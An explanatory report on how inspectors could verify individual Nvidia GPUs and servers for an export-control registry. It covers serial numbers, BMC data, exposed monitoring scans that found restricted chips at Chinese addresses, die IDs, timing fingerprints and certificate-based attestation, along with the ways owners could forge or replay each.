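When a server starts, its firmware reads the serial number from storage on the main board and writes it, with the server's maker and model, to a table in memory that follows a standard format called SMBIOS. The operating system reads this table, and inventory programs get the information from the operating system.

An administrator can make the operating system or the inventory program report a false serial number. Someone who controls the firmware can put a false number in the firmware's table, and service tools can change the stored number. The serial number is very weak evidence inside a virtual machine, because the virtualisation software builds the table and its administrator can usually choose the contents.

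The BMC can also report these identifiers without relying on the operating system. It typically uses its own wiring to read field-replaceable unit (FRU) data, the serial and part numbers stored in small memory chips on the server's boards. Administrators can view the numbers on the BMC's web page, and programs can request them through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers.

Some BMCs can also list the GPUs' serial numbers. *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023) explains where to find them on the BMCs of Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, but notes that some servers have no BMC or have one that can't list them. Its Redfish example requires a user name and password, so an outside inspector needs the owner's cooperation.

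The guide's sample output shows why an inspector should write down which component each number belongs to. It lists separate board, product and chassis records for the large circuit board that connects several GPU modules. The board and product records have the same serial number, and the chassis serial number is blank. A sample record for one GPU module also has that serial number. The number is probably a placeholder, but in a real inventory a module and the board beneath it should not normally share one.

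The BMC's independence from the operating system is useful against an intruder who controls only the operating system, but much less so against an owner, who controls both. Nvidia notes on its developer site that BMCs can change a server's start-up settings and install firmware, and that a compromised BMC can be difficult or impossible to detect.

Comparing the serial number reported by the operating system with the one on the BMC's page can reveal a forgery made only in the operating system, because the BMC will still show the correct number. But the server's firmware and the BMC may read the number from the same storage, and if someone has rewritten it there, both will report the same false number.

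Outsiders can also reach some BMCs. In 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 of them reachable from the internet, according to SecurityBrief US, and nearly 25,000 gave out data derived from passwords before login. An attacker could use that data to work out the password. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that somebody had put a ransom demand on the BMC login page of one HPE server. Editing a login notice is much easier than falsifying a list of hardware, so the incident doesn't show that intruders alter serial numbers. Still, it means an owner caught with a false number could blame a hacker, and an inspector might struggle to disprove it.

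### Why service staff rewrite serial numbers

Stored serial numbers have to be changeable because failed boards get replaced. The main board usually holds the server's serial number, and a spare arrives with no number or a different one. The technician therefore writes the original number into the new board. Otherwise, the software would report a number that didn't match the chassis label, the maker's support staff might fail to find the warranty, and the owner's inventory would show one server missing and a new one in its place.

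Manufacturers need tools that can set a server's serial number, and repair companies and technicians in many countries need to use them. Unauthorised people probably have copies too. Someone with such a tool can give a server a false serial number without soldering.

An honest repair can look like a forgery. If a technician replaces a server's main board but forgets to copy the old serial number to it, the stored number won't match the label. A correct repair keeps the old number on the new board, so over several years an owner could replace most of a server's parts without changing its serial number.

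Inspectors can look for other evidence of the repair. FRU data often includes a production date for each board, as Nvidia's Redfish example does. A main board made a year after the server was sold must be a replacement, and the owner should have an invoice or service report for it. The maker may also have recorded the failed board's serial number when it was returned. A forger with the right tools might change the production date too, but usually couldn't change the maker's records.

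GPU modules are simpler in principle, because a replacement is a different unit and should keep its own serial number. The owner should report the change to the registry. If someone copied the old module's number into the replacement, the registry entry would appear correct, but the original module might still be working somewhere else.

### GPUs that were visible from the internet

Lava, an Israeli company, inadvertently showed how much regulators could learn from software identifiers when owners aren't preparing for an inspection. It searched for servers running DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that collects readings from a server's GPUs and publishes them for the operator's monitoring system. The tool is meant for private networks, but some operators had left it open to the internet.

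In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed GPU monitoring data without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers reported more than 12,000 different GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. Anyone who knew a server's address could read the exact GPU model, UUID, temperature, power use, workload and any errors. The sample output of Nvidia's *DCGM-Exporter* attaches the UUID to the readings.

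Nearly 300 organisations had exposed servers, probably without realising what they were revealing. Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, confirmed that its customers had set up all the exposed copies of DCGM Exporter on its infrastructure. Lava's co-founder, Yakir Kadkoda, told Cybernews (*Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*) that customers often don't know exactly "what they're inheriting or exposing".

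Lava also found a flaw, which Nvidia has since fixed, that let a stranger crash the monitoring tool. The published accounts don't describe any way for a stranger to change the model names or UUIDs. Lava could sometimes also find a server's network equipment and software versions through a second monitoring program. On one server, these details were enough to identify the model as a Dell PowerEdge XE9680.

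#### The 32 chips at Chinese addresses

On 22 October 2026 Lava published a second post, about the servers whose internet addresses appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA, these servers reported 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 B300s, which belong to the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the GPUs in the Shanghai rack. In total there were 374 Blackwell GPUs of four models, about 86% of them in groups of eight, as in a large AI server. If the B300s were also in groups of eight, they would fill four servers. Lava also counted 1,156 RTX 4090s, which have been under American export restrictions since 2023, and 160 RTX 4090Ds, a version Nvidia made for China.

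The total of 4,724 for China is somewhat uncertain. Earlier in October, Help Net Security had reported 1,967 GPUs in China, 5,274 in the United States and 2,054 in Romania, out of slightly more than 12,000. If China had 4,724 of that sample, the three countries would account for practically all of it. The two posts therefore probably used different samples or different ways of assigning addresses to countries, but the published accounts don't explain which.

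Lava cautioned that an internet address is not definitive evidence of location, because a proxy or a private network can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. It also said that the finding didn't establish an export-control violation.

Lava's post doesn't name China Telecom, but some of the coverage does. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* relied on a report by The Information for the link. China Telecom sells internet connections to other companies, so an address in its network doesn't show that it owns the server.

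Nvidia didn't deny the finding, but its response didn't explain how 32 B300s came to be reporting from Chinese addresses. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and media had found "insignificant diversion", which recent court cases put at "less than one half of one percent", and called smuggling "a nonfactor". The spokesperson didn't specify what the percentage is a share of, but also mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

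#### How much the scan proves

The model names and UUIDs in Lava's data were reported by the servers over an unencrypted connection. Anyone could write a program that returned similar text for GPUs that don't exist. But someone in China would have little apparent reason to invent restricted GPUs on a page they didn't expect outsiders to read. Smuggling of B300s is also plausible, since prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of them to China. The reports are probably accurate about the hardware, but they are somewhat weaker evidence of where it is.

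The same data would be much weaker evidence if it came from an owner who expected an inspection. Any monitoring program that the owner installs, including the one described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, has this weakness unless the GPU signs the readings itself.

The UUIDs could have helped investigators more than the addresses did. Gigabyte traced a rack in Shanghai to its first buyer from a printed serial number. Lava had UUIDs for the 32 B300s, but no public record links a UUID to a sale, and UUIDs aren't printed on the label or normally listed on the invoice. If Nvidia or the server maker records each module's UUID and serial number during testing, it could use the UUID to find the serial number and then the customer. A registry could require manufacturers to report both numbers for every module they sell.

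## Electronic IDs burned into the chip

Makers of advanced processors generally write an identifying number, called the die ID or electronic chip ID (ECID), into the silicon of every die. A repair workshop can't replace this number as it could a label or a memory chip on a GPU's board.

### How a factory writes the number

Fuses store the die ID. A common kind, the eFuse, is a tiny conducting link on the die that the factory can break with a strong current. A circuit on the die reads an intact link as 0 and a broken one as 1. No electrical signal can restore a broken link.

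Factories burn the ID into the chip during the wafer test, according to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. A wafer is the round slice of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. The test machine checks the dies before the factory cuts them apart, so it can burn each die's position on the wafer into that die.

U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up small computers, includes Nvidia-copyrighted code that assembles a 64-bit chip ID for several generations of Tegra, a line of Nvidia processors for mobile and embedded devices.

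| Part of the ID | Bits | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | 4 | The chip model |
| Vendor code | 4 | The company |
| Fab code | 6 | The factory |
| Lot code | 26 | The production batch |
| Wafer ID | 6 | The wafer within the batch |
| X coordinate | 9 | The die's column on the wafer |
| Y coordinate | 9 | The die's row on the wafer |

The ID is unique because two dies can't occupy the same place on the same wafer. Nobody has to assign numbers or attach a label, but the factory must never reuse a lot code. The Tegra lot code has five characters, each a letter or a digit, which allows about 60 million batches.

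An Nvidia Linux driver lists the same kinds of fuses for later Tegra chips. The H100 and its successors may arrange their IDs differently. A Blackwell GPU has two computing dies, so it could have two die IDs, in which case a registry would have to decide whether to record one or both.

### Reading the ID through the test port

Most complex chips have a test port, often called JTAG after the group that designed it. A tester uses its four pins, and an optional fifth, to send instructions and receive data one bit at a time. The 2013 revision of the port's standard, IEEE 1149.1, added an instruction called ECIDCODE, which makes a chip send out a value "used to identify and track individual integrated circuits" (IEEE 2013).

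The instruction is optional, like everything else the 2013 revision introduced, so a chip can follow the standard without offering it. C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group, told IEEE-USA InSight that reading tools cost less than $250. He also predicted that most digital chips would have an ECID with speed and temperature grades within five years of the standard becoming established. Clark ran a company that sold test technology, which may have influenced his forecast. ASSET InterTech, another chip-testing company, later wrote that the revision had been adopted slowly. IEEE moved the standard to inactive status in March 2024, under its rule for standards that go ten years without revision, and has authorised a project to revise it.

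Reading the ID this way doesn't require opening the chip package. In a finished server, however, the inspector has to reach the board under a large heatsink and find where the port's connections end. They may lead to a connector, to bare metal pads or nowhere useful. The inspector also needs the chip's instruction codes, which normally come from the manufacturer. Chip makers commonly restrict the port before they sell a chip, because someone could also use it to observe or change what happens inside.

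Only the chip maker, the board factory, and perhaps a well-equipped repair workshop can therefore use the port on an AI server. The IEEE 1149.1 Working Group's page *IEEE Std. 1149.1* describes a component inside the system operating the port instead. A server designer could have the BMC do this. The inspector would then not have to open the machine, but the owner's computer would report the result.

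Software can read some die IDs without the test port. Nvidia's *System ECID Information*, written for its automotive chips, describes a 512-bit ECID that an ordinary program can read from a file if a configuration setting allows it. The names in Nvidia's example code suggest that the program receives a hash, a scrambled value computed from the original ID. If so, a registry would need to know how Nvidia computes the hash to compare the value with a factory list.

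For GPUs, Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* doesn't specify where the Per Device Identifier comes from either. The identifier has 64 bits, like the Tegra ID, but that doesn't show it is a die ID.

### What a forger can do to a fuse

Someone with electrical access to the fuses could break more links, but this only turns zeros into ones. As nacicankaya argues, a forger could therefore corrupt an ID but not choose a new one. For two random 64-bit IDs, the chance that the first could be changed into the second this way is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million.

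Real IDs aren't random. Dies from one lot differ only in wafer number and position, which take up 24 bits in the Tegra layout. Even if those bits were random, the chance that breaking more links could turn one die's ID into another's would rise to about one in 1,000, and it would be higher for large dies because they use so few positions. A chip designer can prevent this by also burning an inverted copy of the ID. If anyone breaks another link, the two copies will no longer be exact opposites.

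Writing an arbitrary ID requires a hardware-security laboratory. Its staff would have to strip off the package with chemicals or tools, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and package the die again. This might leave damaged surfaces, poor bonds or traces of acid. Laboratory instruments can detect such residue, but nacicankaya found no published work that used them to catch this kind of tampering. The cost per chip would make the method unattractive for thousands of GPUs, especially since there are much cheaper ways to deceive an inspector.

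### Repairs that set fuses after manufacture

Fuses on some GPUs can be programmed after the chip leaves the factory. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, keep their working data in HBM3, a fast kind of memory. If diagnostics find a faulty memory channel before a customer returns the GPU, Nvidia's repair mechanism can permanently switch off that channel by programming fuses. The GPU keeps working, and the customer may not need a replacement.

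According to an Nvidia advisory, the repair caused genuine GPUs to fail attestation with drivers older than r550.127.05. During attestation, software compares measurements of the GPU's hardware and firmware with the values that Nvidia expects. The repair changed some of the hardware measurements, and the older drivers didn't recognise the new values as legitimate. Nvidia says that these failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver.

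The advisory doesn't mention the die ID. A chip's fuses serve different purposes, so a tool that can switch off a memory channel can't necessarily write to the fuses that hold the ID. The advisory also doesn't suggest that an owner could program any fuse without Nvidia's tools.

A mismatch on a Hopper GPU might mean that someone swapped or altered the hardware, or only that someone repaired its memory. The inspector can install a newer driver and repeat the check. If the GPU still fails, the owner needs a better explanation than the memory repair. The advisory's title mentions versions only up to r550.90.12, but its list also includes 550.113, so r550.127.05 is the safer cutoff.

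### Copying an ID without touching the fuses

Like a serial number, a die ID offers little protection against copying, because an administrator who has read it once can make another server report it without changing any fuse. An inspector can bypass the owner's software by reading the ID through the test port with their own equipment, but the signal still crosses the owner's board, where a skilled workshop could add a small chip that responds in place of the GPU. The inspector might find the extra chip by X-raying the board or comparing it with a genuine one, but this takes a lot of work for each module.

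A private key is much harder to copy than a die ID because it never leaves the chip. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs store such keys in fuses too, so the die ID and the key may have the same physical protection, but only the key can be used to verify that a response is coming live from the chip.

Die IDs are still useful as names. Clark compared them to the serial numbers on banknotes, which help police recognise stolen notes. The ID also stays with the die when a workshop moves the package to another board, unlike the board's serial number.

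The blog post by nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its record of the IDs it has burned. TSMC would compute a hash of each ID, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat this until a single value remained. It would publish that value, which would not reveal the IDs but would change if any entry changed. An insider working with smugglers could then not delete chips from the record unnoticed. TSMC plausibly keeps such a record, since a chip factory needs to trace its defects, but this is an inference.

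With such a record, an inspector could reject an invented die ID, but a copied one would pass. The record would also include dies that never become products, so officials would need packaging and sales data to learn which IDs belong to working GPUs.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Transistors and wires differ slightly from die to die in ways that the factory can't control, and physical unclonable functions (PUFs) rely on those differences. For example, when a chip powers up, some memory cells settle at 0 and others at 1, in a pattern that varies from chip to chip but stays fairly stable on each one.

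A PUF can also authenticate a device through challenge and response. The overview *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes a verifier that compares the device's response with a reference recorded earlier. A strong PUF accepts many different challenges, so the verifier can use a new one each time. The chip generates the response on demand and doesn't have to store a secret permanently.

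GPUs can show such differences without a dedicated circuit. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) told apart computers with identical hardware by running short drawing tasks through a web browser and timing the GPU's execution units, the small processors that share its work. It studied how websites could track people, but the same idea may help to recognise accelerators that weren't designed to be identified this way.

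The best evidence for a data-centre accelerator comes from *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s. Its program makes threads on different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends partly on the individual chip. A seed number controls which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all.

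Eight runs for each GPU and seed served as the registered record, and the other two were tested against it. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Taking the better match from two runs produced no errors, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. These intervals may be too optimistic for a large fleet, because repeated runs on 24 GPUs show less of the variation among GPUs than runs on 480 different ones would.

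Their test was also easier than the one a registry needs. The program always chose the closest registered GPU, so it would have found a match even for an unregistered one. An inspector has to decide whether a module is close enough to its own registry entry. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a limit loose enough to accept every genuine module might also accept a substitute.

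Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, used a different signal, the time a GPU takes to fetch data from a shared memory on the die. This delay varies slightly across the L40's 142 active streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its computing. The pattern of delays distinguished two L40s with 100% accuracy, although their average delays were almost the same. This shows that units of one model can differ, but two GPUs are too few to estimate how often two would look alike.

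Part of the L40 pattern probably comes from which blocks the manufacturer disabled. The full design has 144 blocks, and there are only 10,296 ways to disable two of them. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, many would share the same disabled pair, so the registry would have to rely on finer differences between dies.

The average delay for each block barely changed during an hour at full load, but the finer pattern changed. When Alpay and Başaran trained a program on an idle L40 to recognise which block was running it, its accuracy fell from about 99% to 8.5% once the GPU was busy. Retraining it on a busy GPU brought accuracy back to 91.4%. The test identified blocks within one GPU rather than telling GPUs apart, but it suggests an inspector should take both fingerprints under similar conditions.

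Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found a similar pattern that stayed stable for six hours on an RTX 5090. They also report 100% accuracy in telling two GPUs apart, but one was an RTX 5090 and the other an RTX PRO 6000, which has more active blocks. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can distinguish units of the same model. The method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in calculations and is meant only to identify the class of GPU.

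#### Why registries can't rely on them yet

A fixed fingerprint, like a die ID, can be recorded and replayed. Tee and Happel point out that an owner could save the first answer, move the GPU and send the saved answer to every later check. The delay maps of the L40 and RTX 5090 are vulnerable to this attack if the inspector reads them through the owner's machine. Alpay and Alpay add cryptographic hashes to their results, which make later edits to the record detectable but don't prove that the original timings were genuine.

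Using a new seed for each check would prevent simple replay, but someone would have to record the answer to every seed before the GPU leaves the factory. At 2.9 seconds a run and eight runs per seed, recording enough answers for five years of checks would take about 23 minutes per GPU for monthly checks and nearly 12 hours for daily ones. Anyone who stole the answers could impersonate the GPU, so the registry would have to guard them much more carefully than a list of serial numbers. The MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) describes a manufacturing method that avoids storing secret fingerprint data on an outside server, but it can't help with chips that already exist.

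Nobody has shown that an attacker can't predict the answers. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of why the GPU behaves as it does, and say that it would need to be tested by repeated attempts to break it. They haven't established whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use. A repair that disables a memory channel might alter them, in which case the registry would have to record the GPU again.

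For GPUs already in data centres, an inspector would have to take the first fingerprint on site. If the owner had already swapped a module, the inspector would register the substitute as genuine. Later visits could show only whether the same GPU was still there, and only if its fingerprint had stayed stable.

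## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity with a certificate

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs hold a private key, and Nvidia has signed a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector can check one of these GPUs without having measured it before, which isn't possible with a timing fingerprint.

Nvidia built this system for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. A hospital that rents a GPU in someone else's data centre wants evidence that the GPU is genuine and protected before sending it patient records. An inspector with a registry wants to know which particular GPU it is, but has to work with evidence designed for customers like the hospital.

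Nvidia publishes much more about the results of a check than about the hardware that produces them. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out much of the rest for the H100 by modifying Nvidia's open-source driver and watching its exchanges with the GPU. The same team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published a revised version at a 2026 conference, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues), which describes the certificates one by one. The GPU's firmware is closed, so the team relied on Nvidia's patents for some of the details below.

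### The key and its certificates

The factory burns a device identity key into fuses on each die, and Nvidia issues a certificate for that key. According to the patents, only the Secure Processor, a small processor inside the GPU, can use the key. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that a different processor handles attestation, and Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which account was right. The difference doesn't affect a verifier, because both processors are inside the chip.

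Where the key was created matters more, because if the factory generated it on its own computers, a copy could remain there. "Burned into fuses" could describe such a key or one that the chip generated for itself.

When the GPU starts, each piece of firmware checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece before running it. The GPU then combines the secret in its fuses with hashes of its firmware, called measurements, using a function that nobody can practically reverse. From the resulting secret, it derives a second key pair, the attestation key. The same GPU with the same firmware should derive the same attestation key every time. Installing different firmware changes the measurements, so the key should change too.

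The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier needs five certificates, including this one. Gu and colleagues extracted all five from an H100 and its driver.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy instead | The starting point, which Nvidia signs with its own root key |
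| Model | The driver | Probably a link for one model or family of GPU, judging by its name |
| Provisioner | The driver | The authority that signs the certificates of individual GPUs |
| Device identity | The GPU | The public key of one particular GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU | The public key that checks this GPU's reports |

The verifier checks each certificate's signature against the certificate above it. It must use its own copy of the root certificate because the owner controls the driver and could otherwise create a fake root and four certificates beneath it, all with matching signatures.

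### The challenge and the signed report

The verifier challenges the GPU with a new random 32-byte number, called a nonce, which the GPU includes in a signed report. An inspector has to generate the nonce personally, or on a machine the GPU's owner doesn't control, because an owner who chooses the nonce can reuse an old report.

The request uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. In SPDM, a requester asks for certificates and signed measurements, and a responder supplies them. On an H100, the requester is in Nvidia's driver on the host, and the responder runs on the GPU System Processor, a small processor that manages the GPU.

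The GPU's signed report takes the same path as a serial number, through NVML and the driver. A user of Nvidia's developer forum traced this path in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. An owner who has altered the driver can block the report, but any change to its contents would invalidate the signature.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the board firmware that helps start the GPU. The verifier checks the signature against the attestation certificate and checks that the report contains the right nonce.

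The inspector should take the raw report and certificates away and check them on another computer, because a program on the owner's machine that prints "pass" is as easy to fake as a serial number on the screen.

### Revocation and reference values

Nvidia can revoke a certificate, for example if it learns that someone has extracted the key, so the verifier asks an Nvidia server for the status of each certificate in the chain. The server signs its reply, which includes its own nonce, so an owner can't reuse a reply from before the revocation. A log in the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* shows these checks running on an H100, first on the certificate chain, then on revocation, then on the nonce.

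Finally, the verifier checks the firmware. It uses the version numbers in the report to download two reference files from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, that list the measurements Nvidia expects. After checking Nvidia's signature on the files, the verifier compares the expected measurements with those in the report.

This step is useful even though the GPU refuses to run firmware without Nvidia's signature. Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still contain flaws, and Nvidia may have withdrawn it. An owner could install an old signed version on purpose. The verifier can see from the report which version is running.

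The forum user who traced the request path was asking what the measurements in the "driver" reference file cover. They plausibly cover only the firmware that the driver package loads onto the GPU, not the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system. An inspector therefore shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the host's software is trustworthy.

### The number that identifies one GPU

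Nvidia calls each statement in an attestation result a claim. The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU, most of which report whether a check succeeded or which firmware version is running. One claim, "ueid", identifies the individual GPU, and Nvidia explains it only as "Universal Entity Id".

Intel (2026) documents a service that can check Nvidia GPUs and gives a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, each with a different 48-digit number in the "ueid" field. Blackwell GPUs have two computing dies, but the sample shows one identifier per GPU, so a registry that used this number would count packages rather than dies.

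Neither page explains how Nvidia derives the number. It may be the serial number of one of the GPU's certificates, because a 48-digit number takes about 160 bits, the maximum length of a certificate's serial number under the usual internet standard. The number should never change if it comes from the device identity certificate, but it could change when the owner updates the firmware if it comes from the attestation certificate. After such a change, the registry would show one GPU disappearing and a new one arriving.

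A registry can avoid this uncertainty by storing the public key from the device identity certificate. The GPU provides that certificate in every check, and the key in the fuses doesn't depend on the firmware.

None of the claims contains the serial number printed on the module, and no public list links the claims to serial numbers. Suppose an inspector in Malaysia has an invoice with eight serial numbers and a server whose eight GPUs all pass the check. The result shows that the GPUs are genuine Nvidia products, but not that they are the ones on the invoice. The owner could have shipped the invoiced GPUs to China and installed eight others.

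Version 1.0 of the claims included the GPU's UUID, which software can connect to a serial number on the same machine. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't list it. Nvidia describes the value as "UUID of the GPU", which doesn't make clear whether the GPU signed it or the verifier got it from the driver. If it came from the driver, an altered driver could have supplied a false one.

A registry can still use the certificates if somebody records which device certificate belongs to which module serial number. Nvidia could do this most reliably, by reporting both when it sells a module. For modules already in use, an inspector could collect both on a first visit, preferably with the module in a trusted machine. As with fingerprints, if the owner has already put a false label on the module, the registry will record the wrong match, but the inspector would at least know that the module contains a genuine GPU.

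The "hwmodel" claim may also be less specific than a registry needs. Its value in Intel's sample is "GB100", the name of a chip design. Nvidia sometimes sells several products with the same design, including the H100 and the H20, a slower version it made for China. If the claim contains only the design name, an inspector would need other evidence, such as a performance test, to tell a controlled product from a permitted one.

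### Longer chains on network adapters and switch trays

Many of the Nvidia network adapters that connect AI servers to each other also have certificates. Their certificate chains are longer than the GPU's and follow a standard called DICE, in which each stage of the start-up process derives a new key from the previous stage's secret and a hash of the next stage's code.

Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* documents six levels on one of its newest adapters.

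| Level | When it is created | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Nvidia includes them in the adapter's software image | The path to Nvidia's root, probably identical on many adapters |
| L4 | Nvidia writes it to protected memory during manufacture | The identity of one adapter |
| L5 | The adapter generates it at start-up | A hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that Nvidia can update |
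| L6 | The adapter generates it at start-up | A hash of the main firmware, and the key that signs measurements |

The older ConnectX-7 has one more level. L1 to L4 work the same way, but the key that signs the measurements belongs to the L7 certificate, according to Nvidia's *ConnectX7 Certificates*. For both models, a registry should store L4, because the certificates from L5 upwards exist only in temporary memory and at least some of them change with the firmware.

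An inspector can use these layers to interpret a change. If an adapter's L4 is the same as last year but its L6 is different, the owner has probably updated the firmware. If L4 is different, this is either another adapter or one that has had an unusual repair.

Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) describes how a verifier collects this evidence from its network devices. After agreeing on a protocol version and algorithms, the verifier can use separate commands to request the certificates, send a challenge and ask for the measurements. All the signatures use 384-bit elliptic-curve keys.

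#### Separate security chips

Some parts can't protect a key themselves, so Nvidia puts a small security chip next to them on the board, which it calls an external root of trust. The chip holds a private key, measures the firmware in the part's storage and signs the result.

The switch trays of the GB200 NVL, the predecessor of the GB300 rack in Shanghai, have five, according to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*: one each for the BMC, the main processor's start-up firmware and a programmable chip, and two for the switches that connect the rack's GPUs.

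These certificates identify the security chips. If a repair workshop replaced a switch but left its security chip in place, the certificate would probably stay the same. An inspector should therefore treat such a certificate as identifying the board, whereas a GPU's own certificate identifies the chip that does the computing.

Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) specifies that eRoT security chips accept only certificates that chain to an Nvidia root certificate. ConnectX adapters have spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains.

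The tray also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to protect keys. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a chain of four certificates: Nvidia's root, an intermediate authority for TPMs, an authority at the manufacturing facility, and the TPM's own attestation key. An investigator could use the third certificate to learn roughly where Nvidia or its contractor set up the tray. Nvidia can also withdraw trust from one facility's authority without revoking every tray it has sold. The TPM's maker has certified another key in the TPM, so anyone forging the whole component would have to defeat both companies' certificates.

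#### Collecting the evidence

The BMC collects the reports from the five security chips. An inspector with a login from the owner can request them over the network through Redfish. The TPM's report comes through different network ports because the BMC can't supply it.

The nonce is optional in the tray's own command-line tool, and Nvidia notes that the BMC generates one if the user doesn't provide one. An inspector who accepts a report with a nonce from the BMC can't be sure the report is new, because the owner could have saved it before moving the tray.

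### What each generation can prove

Certificates can't help with every GPU a registry would want to cover.

| Generation | Examples | What its GPUs can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Nothing a registry should rely on |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | A certified identity and signed measurements |
| Blackwell | B100, B200 | The same as Hopper |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell | Very likely at least as much as Blackwell |

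Ampere is the hardest of these to classify. In a late-2024 forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a reply described SPDM on Ampere as a proof of concept and the feature as "effectively just Hopper" at that time. Nvidia still defines one of its claims as true when the GPU's generation is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", but that definition seems to be out of date, because Intel's sample shows the same claim as true for Blackwell GPUs. An ordinary A100 in a data centre may not be able to complete the check. According to the forum reply, consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 couldn't do so either. RTX 4090s and 4090Ds made up about 28% of the 4,724 Nvidia GPUs that Lava found at Chinese addresses.

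Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one Blackwell GPU as identical to Hopper's, with the same tools and claims. Nvidia has also added support for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, so the feature has spread beyond the largest modules. There is less evidence on Vera Rubin. Red Hat (2026), a software company that works with Nvidia on confidential computing, calls Rubin the third generation of GPUs to support it, but doesn't describe Rubin's certificates.

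#### Whether confidential-computing mode must be on

The H100 can run with confidential computing on or off, and the setting affects how much work it takes to check the chip's identity. In a late 2024 forum thread, *GPU authenticity*, a buyer suspected that two H100s were counterfeit or refurbished, partly because a warranty sticker covered one of the screws. The reply said the buyer could authenticate the chips by turning on confidential computing, using an Intel or AMD processor with its own confidential-computing features, installing a protected virtual machine and running the attestation there. If the attestation succeeded, the reply said, it would show that the chips were authentic "to a degree of certainty".

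An inspector could hardly ask for confidential computing mode to be turned on across a data centre. Changing the mode requires resetting the GPU, which interrupts its work. On the server that Gu and colleagues tested, the mode didn't support several GPUs working together, and a large training run needs thousands. Nvidia's terms also require a paid licence for commercial use of confidential computing.

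Nvidia's newer toolkit, the Attestation SDK, seems to remove this obstacle. Its documentation lists requirements for confidential computing separately from those for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", which requires only a supported GPU and a way to collect the evidence. The documentation doesn't name the supported GPUs, so a registry would have to test each model it plans to cover. If non-CC attestation works on ordinary H100s, an inspector could check a server's GPUs without a protected virtual machine.

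### What the verifier needs from Nvidia

A verifier depends on Nvidia for root certificates, reference values and revocation status.

Root certificates are the easiest to obtain because they are public. They rarely change, so an inspector can keep a copy on a laptop. Nvidia's Device Identity Services website lets anyone download certificates and public keys for its devices, including the roots for the ConnectX-7 adapter and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. With the right root and a fresh nonce, an inspector can verify offline that a certified GPU signed a report.

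Reference values and revocation status have to come from Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service can also do the entire verification. The verifier sends it a report and certificates, and it returns a signed result that includes the nonce. An inspector can check Nvidia's signature on that result even if it arrived through the owner's network.

A verifier that runs locally still depends on Nvidia. Intel offers a version of its service that checks GPU evidence on a customer's own equipment, but according to its documentation, this version still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. It replaces only the call that would have sent the evidence to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the same arrangement for its own software.

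Sites without an internet connection can use Trust Outpost, a product that stores copies of both kinds of data locally. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The stored revocation data is only as recent as its last update, so it could miss a certificate that Nvidia revoked the day before an inspection.

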